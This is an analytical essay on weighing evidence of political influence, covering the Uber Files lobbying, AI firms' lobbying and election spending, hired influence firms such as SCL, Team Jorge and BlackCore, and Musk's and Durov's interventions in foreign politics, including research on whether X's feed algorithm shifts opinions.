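Neelie Kroes, a Dutch politician, was a European commissioner until 2014. At the time, former commissioners had to wait 18 months before lobbying for a company on matters they had handled. DutchNews' *Former commissioner Neelie Kroes ‘breached ethics rules’ by lobbying for Uber* (2022) reports that she contacted Prime Minister Mark Rutte and senior officials during this period, although she had been told doing so would break the rules. According to ICIJ's *Macron, Kroes under pressure as Uber Files puts spotlight on high-power lobbying*, she pressed Dutch politicians to intervene with authorities investigating Uber. Kroes has denied having any formal or informal role at the company before May 2016, when she joined its policy advisory board.

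Former commissioner Neelie Kroes had earlier asked the European Commission for permission to work for Uber. The Commission intended to refuse, but the public learned this only after the leak, according to Brussels Signal's *EC sought to cover up request by former commissioner Neelie Kroes* (2023). MacGann said that publicity would have deterred Uber from working with her, or at least made it wait. If he is right, publishing the refused application might have prevented much of the problem.

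The Dutch magazine LINDA. reported that OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, later opened an investigation. Even OLAF's report is hard to use as evidence. In AskTheEU's *Report Neelie Kroes*, someone who obtained a copy complains that OLAF blacked out names and, in places, the context.

### Uber's reply and its failures

Uber said in 2022 that it would not make excuses for behaviour that did not fit its present values, and asked the public to judge it on the previous five years. It also said that it should never have used its software to thwart legitimate investigations, and that it had stopped doing so in 2017, when Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick. Uber thus conceded most of the facts, but its reply does not show what the lobbying achieved.

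Access to powerful people is poor evidence that a company got what it wanted. Uber's lobbying often achieved little. Uber had to close UberPop. In July 2016 MacGann asked the American ambassador in Paris for help against a bill that would stop Uber from using drivers licensed for group transport, but Parliament passed it that December. MacGann told the inquiry that Uber had spent a lot of money in France for few concrete results. ICIJ's *The Uber Files* (2022) also describes a failed attempt to enter Russia through allies of President Vladimir Putin.

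### What outsiders could have seen

| Step | Visible at the time | Revealed by the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal service | Court rulings and taxi protests | Uber's use of UberPop as a bargaining tool |
| Access to Macron | His public support for Uber and a reported meeting at Davos in 2016 | Earlier meetings, text messages and the two-part plan |
| Paid studies | A note that Uber had paid | Emails that anticipated the conclusions |
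| Investors as go-betweens | Google's investment | Google's introduction to the ministry |
| Former officials | Their new jobs | Kroes's contacts during her waiting period |
| Amendments | Identical wording from different political groups | Uber's emails containing the drafts |
| Kill switch | Computers that lost access during inspections | Executives' orders to cut the connection |

Almost every step of Uber's lobbying left some public trace, but the traces were ambiguous because a company can hire a former adviser or pay for a study for ordinary reasons. An official in 2015 could have found enough to start asking questions, but probably not enough to prove the case.

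### A search routine

An investigator can look for similar traces in five places, starting from one decision that the company wanted.

1. Lobbying registers. Note who lobbied on the decision, when and for whom, including law firms and trade associations. Then check what the register leaves out. France's register, which dates from 2017, covers only contacts that the lobbyist initiates, and only if that person makes more than ten a year. The head of the authority that runs it told the inquiry that it would have shown that Uber had met a minister, but not which minister or how often.

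2. Ministers' diaries. Compare them with building entry logs, the diaries of advisers and any records from the company. Macron's early meetings with Kalanick were missing from his public diary, which broke no rule at the time. A gap like this is a reason to request messages and minutes, but it does not prove misconduct.

3. Revolving-door appointments. List the officials who worked on the decision and where they went next. Ask for applications to take outside jobs as well as approvals, since Kroes's application would have revealed more than her later appointment did.

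4. Research funding. Get the contract and find out when the authors settled on their conclusions, who chose the data and whether other researchers could check it. Uber's confidentiality agreement prevented Landier and Thesmar from sharing theirs.

5. Draft amendments. Compare them with the company's position papers and with amendments from other parties. Laws repeat many standard phrases, so an ordinary sentence in common means little. An unusual number or a copied mistake is much better evidence of a shared source.

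Even a perfect match shows only who wrote the text, not why an MP tabled it. Belot said he tabled Uber's amendments because he agreed with them, and another MP pointed out that unions and campaign groups send drafts too. The investigator should also run the same search on the company's opponents. France's largest taxi company lobbied hard, and its chairman described 75 hours of negotiations at the interior ministry in 2015. If the search finds similar contacts on both sides, those contacts do little to explain why one side won.

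Simonnet proposes registering contacts regardless of who initiates them, to make the search easier. Her report also recommends that ministers and MPs publish their meetings with organisations and say whether they received draft text.

### AI firms and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was a natural target for lobbying because it regulates foreign developers who sell in Europe. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft law. TIME obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that could have put systems such as ChatGPT into the law's "high-risk" category, which carries much stricter duties. The text the European Parliament approved that month did not contain the amendment.

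This resembles the fifth step of the routine, and the result is suggestive. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and many legislators also thought that the law should regulate risky uses rather than general-purpose models. OpenAI said that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request. That may well be true, and France's register would not record contact that policymakers had requested.

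OpenAI also put public pressure on the EU in May 2023, when Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the remark within days. The threat does not count as steering, because it was public and the EU could refuse, since Europeans had other suppliers. The private paper was also lobbying, and a journalist could get it by asking. No public evidence comparable to the Uber Files shows an AI firm secretly agreeing a plan with a European minister, though in 2015 there was none about Uber either.

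In Europe, the third step leads to Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, who later became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and held shares in it. In 2023 he argued publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models, while the French government was asking for lighter ones. His role was public, but an investigator would still want to know about any private contacts with his former colleagues.

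### The count of nearly 3,000 lobbying actions

*Big Tech's Invisible Hand*, led by the Brazilian news organisation Agência Pública and the Latin American journalism centre CLIP, is the largest attempt to trace technology lobbying outside Europe and the United States. The two organisations and their partners in 13 countries identified 2,977 attempts to influence governments and legislatures. They drew on public records, freedom of information requests and interviews, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigative report exposes Big Tech's invisible hand*. The attempts involved 1,516 company representatives and took place in ten countries and the EU, mostly between 2019 and June 2025.

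The 2,977 actions average about 42 a year in each place (2,977 ÷ 11 ÷ 6.5), or less than one a week for all the companies together. The true figure is almost certainly much higher. Agência Pública reports that lobbyists in Brazil visited legislators hundreds of times over a single bill to regulate online platforms. They also hired a former president, Michel Temer, and supported campaigns that looked independent. Agência Pública's *The Block Party* (2025) found 75 government-relations staff working for 15 technology companies in the country.

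The count is useful as a list of leads, but not for ranking countries by corporate influence. Brazil and most of Latin America do not regulate lobbying, so a country with good records may appear to have more lobbying than a country without records. The total also covers companies such as Meta, Amazon and the retailer Mercado Libre, and most of it predates the recent government deals with AI firms. Most importantly, it includes ordinary meetings, which the investigation does not claim were illegal.

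The first step is easier in Chile than in Brazil. Since 2014 Chilean officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so anyone can look up who asked the science ministry for a meeting before it signed with OpenAI. But the law exempts information that an authority has expressly requested, so the monthly meetings under the memorandum may never appear in the register.

### AI firms' spending on American elections

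AI firms and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups at home in the United States before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center advocates tighter campaign finance rules. Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

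OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded one political network, Leading the Future. Its rival, Public First, supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million (about 42 percent) to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores. As the public turned against data centres, the networks became more cautious, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

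This spending is good evidence that people who run AI firms are willing to spend large sums to influence who makes the law. ITT's $350,000 in Chile was tiny by comparison, even after adjusting for inflation. The spending also shows that people in the industry want different things, since some of the money was used to counter the rest.

But it is weak evidence of how these firms behave abroad. The spending is legal in the United States, and Sledge could trace it through official election records. Brazil and Chile ban companies from giving to election campaigns, and American law makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials or candidates to win business. A firm that wanted to do the same there would have to break the law and hide the money, which is a much bigger step than spending legally at home.

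Evidence that AI firms are funding Chilean candidates would be in Chile, in campaign accounts and in the firms' payments to local consultants, law firms and research institutes. An investigator in Santiago should therefore not treat the $180 million as a sign of such funding.

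## Judging claims about hired election influence

Some consultants listed in a company's accounts may be influence-for-hire firms, which clients pay to change opinion or votes covertly. Claims about these firms need careful checking, because the firms exaggerate their power to attract customers, and losing candidates have their own reasons to believe those claims.

### How the business works

The client is usually a party, a government or a rich supporter, and often pays through a go-between. The firm surveys voters or buys data about them, then decides whom to persuade, anger or discourage from voting. It writes posts and sets up imitation news sites, and spreads them through accounts of invented people. Some firms also look for damaging material about opponents, occasionally by hacking. The firm hides the client throughout, so a voter thinks a message comes from a neighbour or a local newspaper.

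Selling influence is different from using it for one's own interests. In Guatemala, United Fruit was protecting its land, while Edward Bernays was earning a fee. Uber and the consultancy iStrat had a similar relationship in France. If a Kenyan president hires a British firm to smear a rival, the president is running a hidden campaign with foreign help. The case looks more like ITT's if a foreign company pays for the smear to protect its own business. An investigator should therefore identify the client and check whether the influence firm expected anything beyond its fee, such as a government contract after the election.

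### SCL and Cambridge Analytica abroad

SCL, a British company, ran election campaigns in many countries and later used the brand name Cambridge Analytica. It closed in 2018 after newspapers revealed that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

In Kenya, Cambridge Analytica and its client both acknowledged some work, but their accounts leave its extent uncertain. Channel 4 News secretly filmed a senior executive, Mark Turnbull, saying the firm had twice rebranded President Uhuru Kenyatta's party, written its manifesto and staged nearly every part of his campaigns. A party official said only that it had hired an SCL affiliate for branding in 2017. Many people blamed Cambridge Analytica for that year's most notorious online attacks on the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, but Privacy International traced them to Harris Media, a Texas company.

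SCL said it had provided advertising for Nigerian President Goodluck Jonathan's 2015 campaign. Former employees told the Guardian that Israeli contractors had brought in hacked material about his opponent, Muhammadu Buhari. SCL denied using any. Brittany Kaiser, a former SCL director, told British MPs that she had introduced Jonathan to Israeli consultants but that nobody had commissioned them to do anything illegal, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, part of a joint investigation by 30 news organisations. Jonathan lost to Buhari by about 2.6 million votes.

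The claim about Trinidad and Tobago is the most dramatic and the least supported. In a sales pitch shown in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack*, SCL's Alexander Nix appears to take credit for "Do So", a 2010 movement that encouraged young people not to vote. According to the pitch, the movement kept young Afro-Trinidadians at home and swung the election by about 6 percent. But Trinidadians trace its crossed-arms gesture to a pensioner who refused to let the prime minister into his yard. Turnout rose from about 66 percent in 2007 to 69 percent in 2010, and the winning coalition led by about 20 points. Young Afro-Trinidadians may still have voted less, but even a 6-point swing would not explain the result.

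Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined 31 of SCL's servers and more than 300,000 documents. It concluded in its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), that SCL mostly used well-known methods and common technology. SCL did most of its data science with free software libraries. It claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. The largest collections the regulator listed held about 3,000 items on each of 100 million people and 500 on each of 160 million. SCL's predictions about people outside its training data were probably much less accurate than its tests suggested, and some of its own staff doubted them.

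The ICO confirmed that SCL had received data on about 30 million American voters that an academic had harvested through a Facebook quiz, and it criticised how the firm handled data. It could not determine which campaigns had used the harvested data. The letter is evidence that SCL oversold its technology, but it does not discuss Kenya, Nigeria or Trinidad and Tobago, so it cannot be used to establish what SCL did there. In 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running companies because SCL had offered services such as bribery stings and campaigns to discourage voting. It is easier to prove that a firm offered such services than that it provided them.

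### Whether psychological targeting changes votes

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017, which reached 3.5 million people on Facebook. Advertisements matched to people's personalities got up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones. If one viewer in 1,000 normally clicks, a 40 percent increase means 1.4 in 1,000. The advertisements sold products such as cosmetics, and buying these is a much smaller decision than changing parties. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's system chose who saw each advertisement, so the people who saw matched and mismatched ones may have differed in other ways.

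Political experiments have found smaller effects. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of contact and advertising in general elections was zero. In a 2023 study of policy advertisements, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting could make messages 70 percent more persuasive than other strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and targeting by more than one personal characteristic did not help, which weakens the case for buying thousands of data points per voter.

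Targeting may work better on turnout. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested an $8.9 million digital advertising campaign against Donald Trump on two million voters in 2020. It had no average effect on turnout, but raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. In a district with 50,000 of each, that would shift the margin by about 350 votes (200 plus 150), enough to decide only a very close race.

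Almost all this research is American and tests ordinary advertisements. A false accusation of rape the week before a vote might have a larger effect, especially where voters have weaker party loyalties. A claim that a hired firm decided an election still needs evidence from that election.

### Team Jorge

In 2022 three journalists posed as agents for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. They recorded Team Jorge, an Israeli group led by Tal Hanan. Hanan quoted €15 million for a presidential campaign and at least €6 million for the short job they described. He claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27.

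The reporters confirmed parts of Hanan's pitch. He opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, an adviser to the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto, and sent a message reading "11" to a businessman. Hanan tried to delete the message but removed only the sender's copy, so the reporters could check with the businessman, who still had it. The reporters also linked more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns that used the group's software. OCCRP concluded that the group appears to have meddled in Kenya's 2022 election, but it could not establish who hired the group. Hanan denied wrongdoing.

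The success rate is much weaker evidence. If the group worked mainly for sitting presidents who would have won four times in five anyway, it would have had about 26 wins in 33 campaigns without changing a vote. The known cases are also less impressive than the total, since Jonathan lost in Nigeria, where Hanan had reportedly worked with Cambridge Analytica, and Ruto won in Kenya despite the hacking.

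A secret intelligence report can seem to confirm such claims independently when it only repeats them. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Team Jorge Offers Covert Cyber-Enabled Influence Activities for Hire* (2023), now public, takes most of its account from the journalists. It also mentions reports that Cambridge Analytica influenced the Brexit referendum. More than two years earlier, the ICO had found that the firm took no part in the campaign beyond some early work on a party's membership data.

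### BlackCore in France, New York, Scotland and Angola

In February 2026, ahead of France's municipal elections in March, false stories about three mayoral candidates from the left-wing party La France Insoumise began to appear online. A site called "Le Blog de Sophie" accused one of rape, and a page impersonating a children's charity accused another of abusing a minor. On 11 June Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published a technical report linking the campaign to BlackCore, an Israeli influence firm. Viginum reached this conclusion in several steps and was less confident in the later ones.

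Four of the sites had been set up within ten days of each other and shared technical features, so Viginum is highly confident that they belonged to one network. Hebrew characters in file names and a TikTok account located in Israel suggested foreign involvement, but this evidence is weaker because anyone can type Hebrew into a file name. The agency also found servers linked to BlackCore that hosted tools for managing fake profiles, and accounts that had spread the French stories and liked posts by a similar network in Angola, where BlackCore had advertised its work. Viginum calls BlackCore "probably" responsible, but it could not identify the client or establish exactly who ran the operation.

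The evidence for other countries varies greatly.

| Place | What Viginum found | Link to BlackCore |
|---|---|---|
| French municipal elections | Six websites and hundreds of fake accounts | Probable |
| New York, 2025 | A few of the same accounts joined local groups, and two shared posts by the mayoral candidate Andrew Cuomo | Weak |
| Scotland, 2026 | 256 accounts posted 1,400 comments, mostly to the first minister and his party | Possible, through several intermediate links |
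| Angola | 48 accounts promoted the government and ruling party | Strong |

In the Scottish case, BlackCore's site shared a server with another web address, which shared a mail server with a fake Palestinian charity. Accounts that commented on the charity's posts also commented on Scottish politicians. For BlackCore to be responsible, each of these three connections has to hold, and the Scottish comments must not have come from another customer renting the same accounts. Another customer is a real possibility because the accounts mostly promoted lifestyle content and cryptocurrency. Even if each of the four steps is 80 percent likely and they are independent, all four together are only about 41 percent likely (0.8⁴).

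Some of the connections Viginum reports add very little evidence. It notes that another Israeli company's site used the same internet addresses as BlackCore's, but the website builder Wix gives several of those addresses to huge numbers of customers. It also describes photographs of businesspeople at a law firm's cocktail party, which can show who knows whom but not who ordered a campaign.

The findings sounded more certain as others repeated them. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, reads the report as suggesting only that the campaign could share characteristics with BlackCore's work. Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026) quotes Viginum's head, who listed Angola and Togo as places where someone appeared to have used the same methods. TRT World presented this as election meddling by BlackCore in its headline, *Israeli firm BlackCore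 meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*. An official should read the original report before acting on a headline.

Angola is the best-documented case because investigators could compare BlackCore's own material with what appeared online. *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a training programme for Angolan government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation. The course began on 19 January and lasted more than 14 weeks, according to *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the research. The trainees' campaign used an invented news page called Agita News. A spreadsheet listed five personas that spread its posts, and the researchers confirmed with high confidence that two were fake. They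 could not identify the trainers or participants, but considered it very likely that the programme took place.

In this case the client seems to have been part of the host government. BlackCore was teaching government employees to deceive their own citizens, rather than steering the government itself, with a general election due in 2027. *Uíge* (2026), from the Angolan investigative news site Maka Angola, reports that a law against fake accounts and coordinated campaigns took effect in August. The site supports some of the law's safeguards but fears that it lets the government decide what is true. An official there would need to ask whether the state will enforce the law against its own employees.

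French authorities have opened a criminal investigation into suspected offences including foreign espionage and election fraud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland*. France has also asked Israel to help identify the client. Payment records could show who the client is, which more analysis of web addresses probably cannot do.

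### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes writing much cheaper. Writers who are paid $5 an hour and produce 30 short comments an hour would cost a campaign about $17,000 for 100,000 comments, while a language model might do the work for less than $100. The saving hardly matters to Team Jorge's clients, because $17,000 is well under 1 percent of its minimum price, but it could matter a lot to a candidate for mayor with $20,000 to spend.

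AI can also make fake accounts harder to recognise, because each can post different text. Team Jorge demonstrated a text-writing tool in December 2022, and Hanan's brother said one operator could run 300 profiles. Viginum found images made with Google's Gemini and comments apparently written by a language model. It still caught the accounts through their timing, such as nine comments that appeared on one video at 12:40. The operators also made mistakes, such as misspelling a candidate's name and replying in French to Angolan government posts.

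Finding an audience remains difficult. The "Blog de Sophie" account on X had 416 followers on 5 March and 13 on 8 March, probably because X had suspended the rest. The fake charity's accusations got no reactions, and Viginum judged that the French campaign as a whole had low visibility. But one Agita News post got almost 200,000 views. Even if each view came from a different Angolan, that would be about 0.5 percent of the population, and views do not show that anyone changed their mind.

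AI developers have reported similar results. In May 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company that had written comments about the war in Gaza and India's election. OpenAI rated this and four other operations no higher than 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In June 2025 it linked a Philippine marketing company to comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an influence-for-hire operation had used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment. The operation promoted several clients' causes, including those of Kenyan politicians. It reached tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its content went viral.

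These reports are useful because only the developer can see what a customer asked its model to write. But the developers chose which cases to publish, and they benefit from appearing vigilant and from finding that the harm was small. They also cannot monitor open-weight models running on someone else's machines. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that added at least 200 websites in about six months and used open-source language models, so banning an account would not stop it.

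### Supplier, unwitting tool or principal

When an AI firm's model turns up in a covert campaign, the firm may have had any of three roles.

| Role | What the AI developer did | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting tool | Served a customer without knowing about the campaign | An ordinary account, and a ban soon after discovery |
| Supplier | Sold or continued the service knowing its purpose | Sales messages, special terms, ignored warnings |
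| Principal | Ordered or paid for the campaign in its own interests | Invoices, instructions to consultants, approved drafts |

On the public evidence, Google was an unwitting tool in France. An image file contains the name of its product, Gemini, which shows that someone used Gemini but not what Google knew. OpenAI had the same role in STOIC's campaign. A developer becomes a supplier if it leaves an account open after a credible warning, so an official who finds such a campaign should notify the developer in writing and record the date.

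A principal, the party that commissions a campaign, is the closest modern equivalent of ITT, and its campaign would count as steering if it changed the result. A supplier that knowingly helped could share responsibility, but someone else decided to run the campaign. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has secretly commissioned a campaign in a foreign election.

If fake accounts in Chile started praising the OpenAI memorandum in text written by ChatGPT, OpenAI would benefit, but so might the minister who signed it or a local company hoping for contracts. An opponent could even have paid for clumsy praise to embarrass OpenAI. The investigator should ask the platform who ran the accounts, ask OpenAI who paid for the ChatGPT subscription, and then trace the invoices of any consultancy involved to its client. OpenAI's misuse reports would be little help in identifying the client,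 because OpenAI would be unlikely to report a campaign it had ordered itself.

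## Judging technology owners' interventions in foreign politics

Some technology owners intervene in foreign politics under their own names, unlike influence-for-hire firms, which hide their clients. Elon Musk, who has owned the social network X (formerly Twitter) since October 2022, has backed or attacked politicians in several countries. Pavel Durov, who owns the messaging service Telegram, made an accusation about Romania's presidential election while people were voting. Their posts are public, so an investigator mostly needs to find out whether they also did something the public couldn't see.

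### Endorsements in Germany and France

On 20 December 2024, two months before Germany's election, Musk posted that only the far-right party AfD could save the country. He then argued for this view in a German newspaper, hosted a live conversation on X with the party's leader, Alice Weidel, and spoke by video at its campaign launch. German law limits donations from outside the EU to political parties to €1,000, so the parliament's administration examined whether the conversation was an illegal donation of airtime.

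Political conviction explains Musk's conduct at least as well as profit does. In his newspaper article he said that his investments in Germany gave him a right to speak. His car company, Tesla, has a factory near Berlin, and the European Commission was already investigating X. But the endorsement was a strange way to protect his businesses. Tesla's German registrations fell by about 60 percent in January 2025 compared with a year earlier, although some buyers were probably waiting for a new model.

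On 15 July 2026, Musk reposted a message about Marine Le Pen's lead in the polls for France's 2027 presidential election and called her "the last hope of France". Le Pen, the candidate of the far-right National Rally, was polling at about 35 percent, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克公开力挺，“她是法国最后的希望* (2026), a Chinese report based on the French press. A week earlier, an appeal court had shortened her ban from standing for office, which allowed her to run. Musk had also supported her in April 2025, when he called her conviction for misusing European Parliament money a persecution.

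Sébastien Chenu, vice-president of the National Rally, said that Musk's support didn't mean the party had any link with him, and asked whether Barack Obama's support for Emmanuel Macron had also been interference. A left-wing MP wanted the French media regulator to investigate.

Musk's business interest is easier to identify in France than in Germany, because Paris prosecutors are seeking to have him and his companies placed under formal investigation. A President Le Pen could not order judges to drop the case, but she could argue in Brussels for lighter rules on platforms. Musk therefore has a plausible business motive, but he also supports politicians with similar views in countries where he faces no such case.

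### Attacks on leaders and offers of money

In January 2025 Musk accused Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, of complicity in the sexual abuse of girls by gangs, because Starmer had been the country's chief prosecutor when some of the cases came to light. He also asked his followers whether America should "liberate" the British people from their government. Musk presented this as a defence of the victims. The Financial Times reported that he had privately discussed with allies how to remove Starmer before the next election. X also had a commercial interest, since Britain's Online Safety Act allows large fines on platforms.

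Of Musk's interventions, this one most plausibly changed a government decision. Ministers had rejected a national inquiry into the gangs, but Starmer agreed to one in June 2025. By then an official audit had recommended it, and opposition parties and some victims had been asking for it for months. Musk's posts probably made the subject harder to ignore, but they were pressure rather than steering, because he acted in public and had no hold over the government.

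The money in Britain is harder to trace. In December 2024 newspapers reported that Musk might give up to $100 million to Reform UK, a right-wing party. Its leader, Nigel Farage, confirmed that he and Musk had discussed money. Foreigners can't give to British parties directly, but a British company they own can if it does business in the country. Musk fell out with Farage in January 2025, and no such donation is on the public record. Tommy Robinson, an anti-Islam activist, later said that Musk had paid for his defence in a criminal trial. If so, the payment helped a political ally without passing through a party's accounts, which officials would normally check.

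In October 2026 France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running large online harassment campaigns against European leaders to influence national debates. AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that Musk had just described immigration to his 241.5 million followers as a gradual invasion. Tjekdet's *Frankrig beskylder Musk for at chikanere europæiske ledere på nettet* (2026) quotes the post in Danish, including Musk's statement that supporters of the invasion were traitors who deserved the fate of all traitors.

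Musk did write this, and leaders who receive threats afterwards may reasonably blame him. But "campaign" implies coordination, and AFP's account of the speech gives no evidence that Musk directed anyone else. Millions of people may repeat his words without being asked. To support the accusation of a campaign, Barrot would need messages to other account holders, payments, or proof that X showed the posts to more people than its normal ranking would have.

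### Refusing a court in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading falsehoods and attacking democracy. Many belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. In April 2024 Musk said that X would restore blocked accounts, and he called for Moraes to resign or be impeached. In August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. Brazil requires foreign platforms to have a representative in the country, so Moraes suspended X nationwide on 30 August. Four other judges supported the order.

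Musk called the orders censorship. They were often secret and blocked whole accounts, including some belonging to elected politicians. Moraes also threatened fines of about $9,000 a day for people who used a VPN to reach X, which even some of his defenders considered excessive. These are serious objections, but they don't allow a company to choose which court orders it follows.

X openly resisted the state but gave in within six weeks. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. Brazil could manage without X because X's roughly 20 million users there had other places to post, while X was losing one of its largest markets. The outcome might have been different in a small country where X had little revenue to lose.

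### Durov and Romania

On 18 May 2025, as Romanians chose between the nationalist George Simion and the centrist Nicușor Dan, Durov wrote that a western European government had asked Telegram to silence conservative voices in Romania. He used a baguette emoji to indicate France. He said he had refused, and later named the head of France's foreign intelligence service as the person who had asked. The service acknowledged contacts with Durov but said they were about terrorism and child abuse images.

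Simion lost by about seven points and asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, partly because of alleged French interference. The court unanimously rejected the request. Durov offered to testify.

Both sides had a reason to mislead. French judges had placed Durov under formal investigation in August 2024 over crimes committed by Telegram's users, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to confirm a request to censor an election. A written list of channels, or either side's notes of the meeting, would be much better evidence than their statements. If the request was real, France tried to steer the election and Durov exposed it. If he invented it, he gave voters a false story when there was almost no time to check it. It would therefore be wrong to list Romania as a proven case of a technology owner interfering in an election.

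### Whether X favours its owner

Secretly changing what a platform shows is quite different from an owner posting an opinion on it. In February 2023 the American newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of them got fewer views than a post by President Joe Biden. Musk called the report bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee.

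Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, looked for a similar change in 2024. They compared engagement with Musk's posts from 1 January to 25 October with engagement for other prominent political accounts, including those of Donald Trump Jr., Tucker Carlson, Kamala Harris and Bernie Sanders. After Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent, retweets by 238 percent and likes by 186 percent, far more than for the other accounts. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* puts the extra views at about 6.4 million, which implies a starting level of about 4.6 million (6.4 ÷ 1.38).

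Comparing Musk's account with others controls for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in Musk. On 13 July a gunman tried to kill Trump, and Musk, the richest man in the world, endorsed Trump within an hour. That gave people good reason to look at Musk's posts even if nobody had changed the ranking. The researchers described the bias only as possible.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing what the same user would see at the same moment with and without the algorithm. Using data from before Twitter became X, it found that Musk got disproportionately more exposure in the algorithmic feed. Right-leaning accounts also did well, but apparently because they posted more agitating content or had attracted Musk's attention, rather than because of their politics. This is good evidence that the algorithm favoured Musk's posts,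 but a system that rewards popular posts could do the same without an order from him.

The platform's tilt to the right also predates Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which nearly two million daily users had a purely chronological feed. In six of seven countries, all except Germany, the algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politicians more than mainstream left-wing ones. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the AfD than from any other party. The difference between the two German results may not reflect a change under Musk, because the earlier study compared mainstream parties, and the later one found that the extremes of the German political spectrum were overrepresented in general, including the left-wing BSW, which Musk had no obvious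 reason to help. AfD posts also attracted a lot of engagement, although this did not fully explain their prominence in the feed.

French officials could run a better test before the election in April and May 2027. Volunteers would record their algorithmic and chronological feeds every week. Suppose posts supporting Le Pen make up 8 percent of the chronological feed and 10 percent of the algorithmic one, a ratio of 1.25. If Musk endorses her again and the ratio rises to 2, while the ratio for equally popular posts supporting her rivals stays at 1.25, a change in the ranking becomes a much more likely explanation than public interest. Only X's internal records could show who made the change and why.

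### What the feed does to opinions

The most direct evidence of an effect comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment run without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them had used the algorithmic feed, X's default.

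People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 points |
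| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 points |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. That would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so they may also react differently to the algorithm.

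The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 percent more likely to appear and liberal ones about 3 percent more likely. It cut posts from news organisations by 58 percent and raised those from political activists by 27 percent. It also strongly favoured popular posts. Those in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A company that only wanted to keep people on its site might therefore have produced the same result. The experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it can't show what he may have changed since.

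It also found no effect on which party people supported. If 15 percent of a country's voters use X regularly, and the algorithm changes the priorities of 5 in every 100 of them, it would change the priorities of 0.75 percent of all voters, many of whom would still vote as before. That share is too small to explain most election results but could matter in a very close one.

Deliberate changes to ranking can also affect feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment, completed by 1,256 people, in which software moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds. Showing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by more than two points on a 100-point scale, according to Graham. The experimenters worked from outside X with a browser tool, but the company's own engineers could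 change every user's feed at once.

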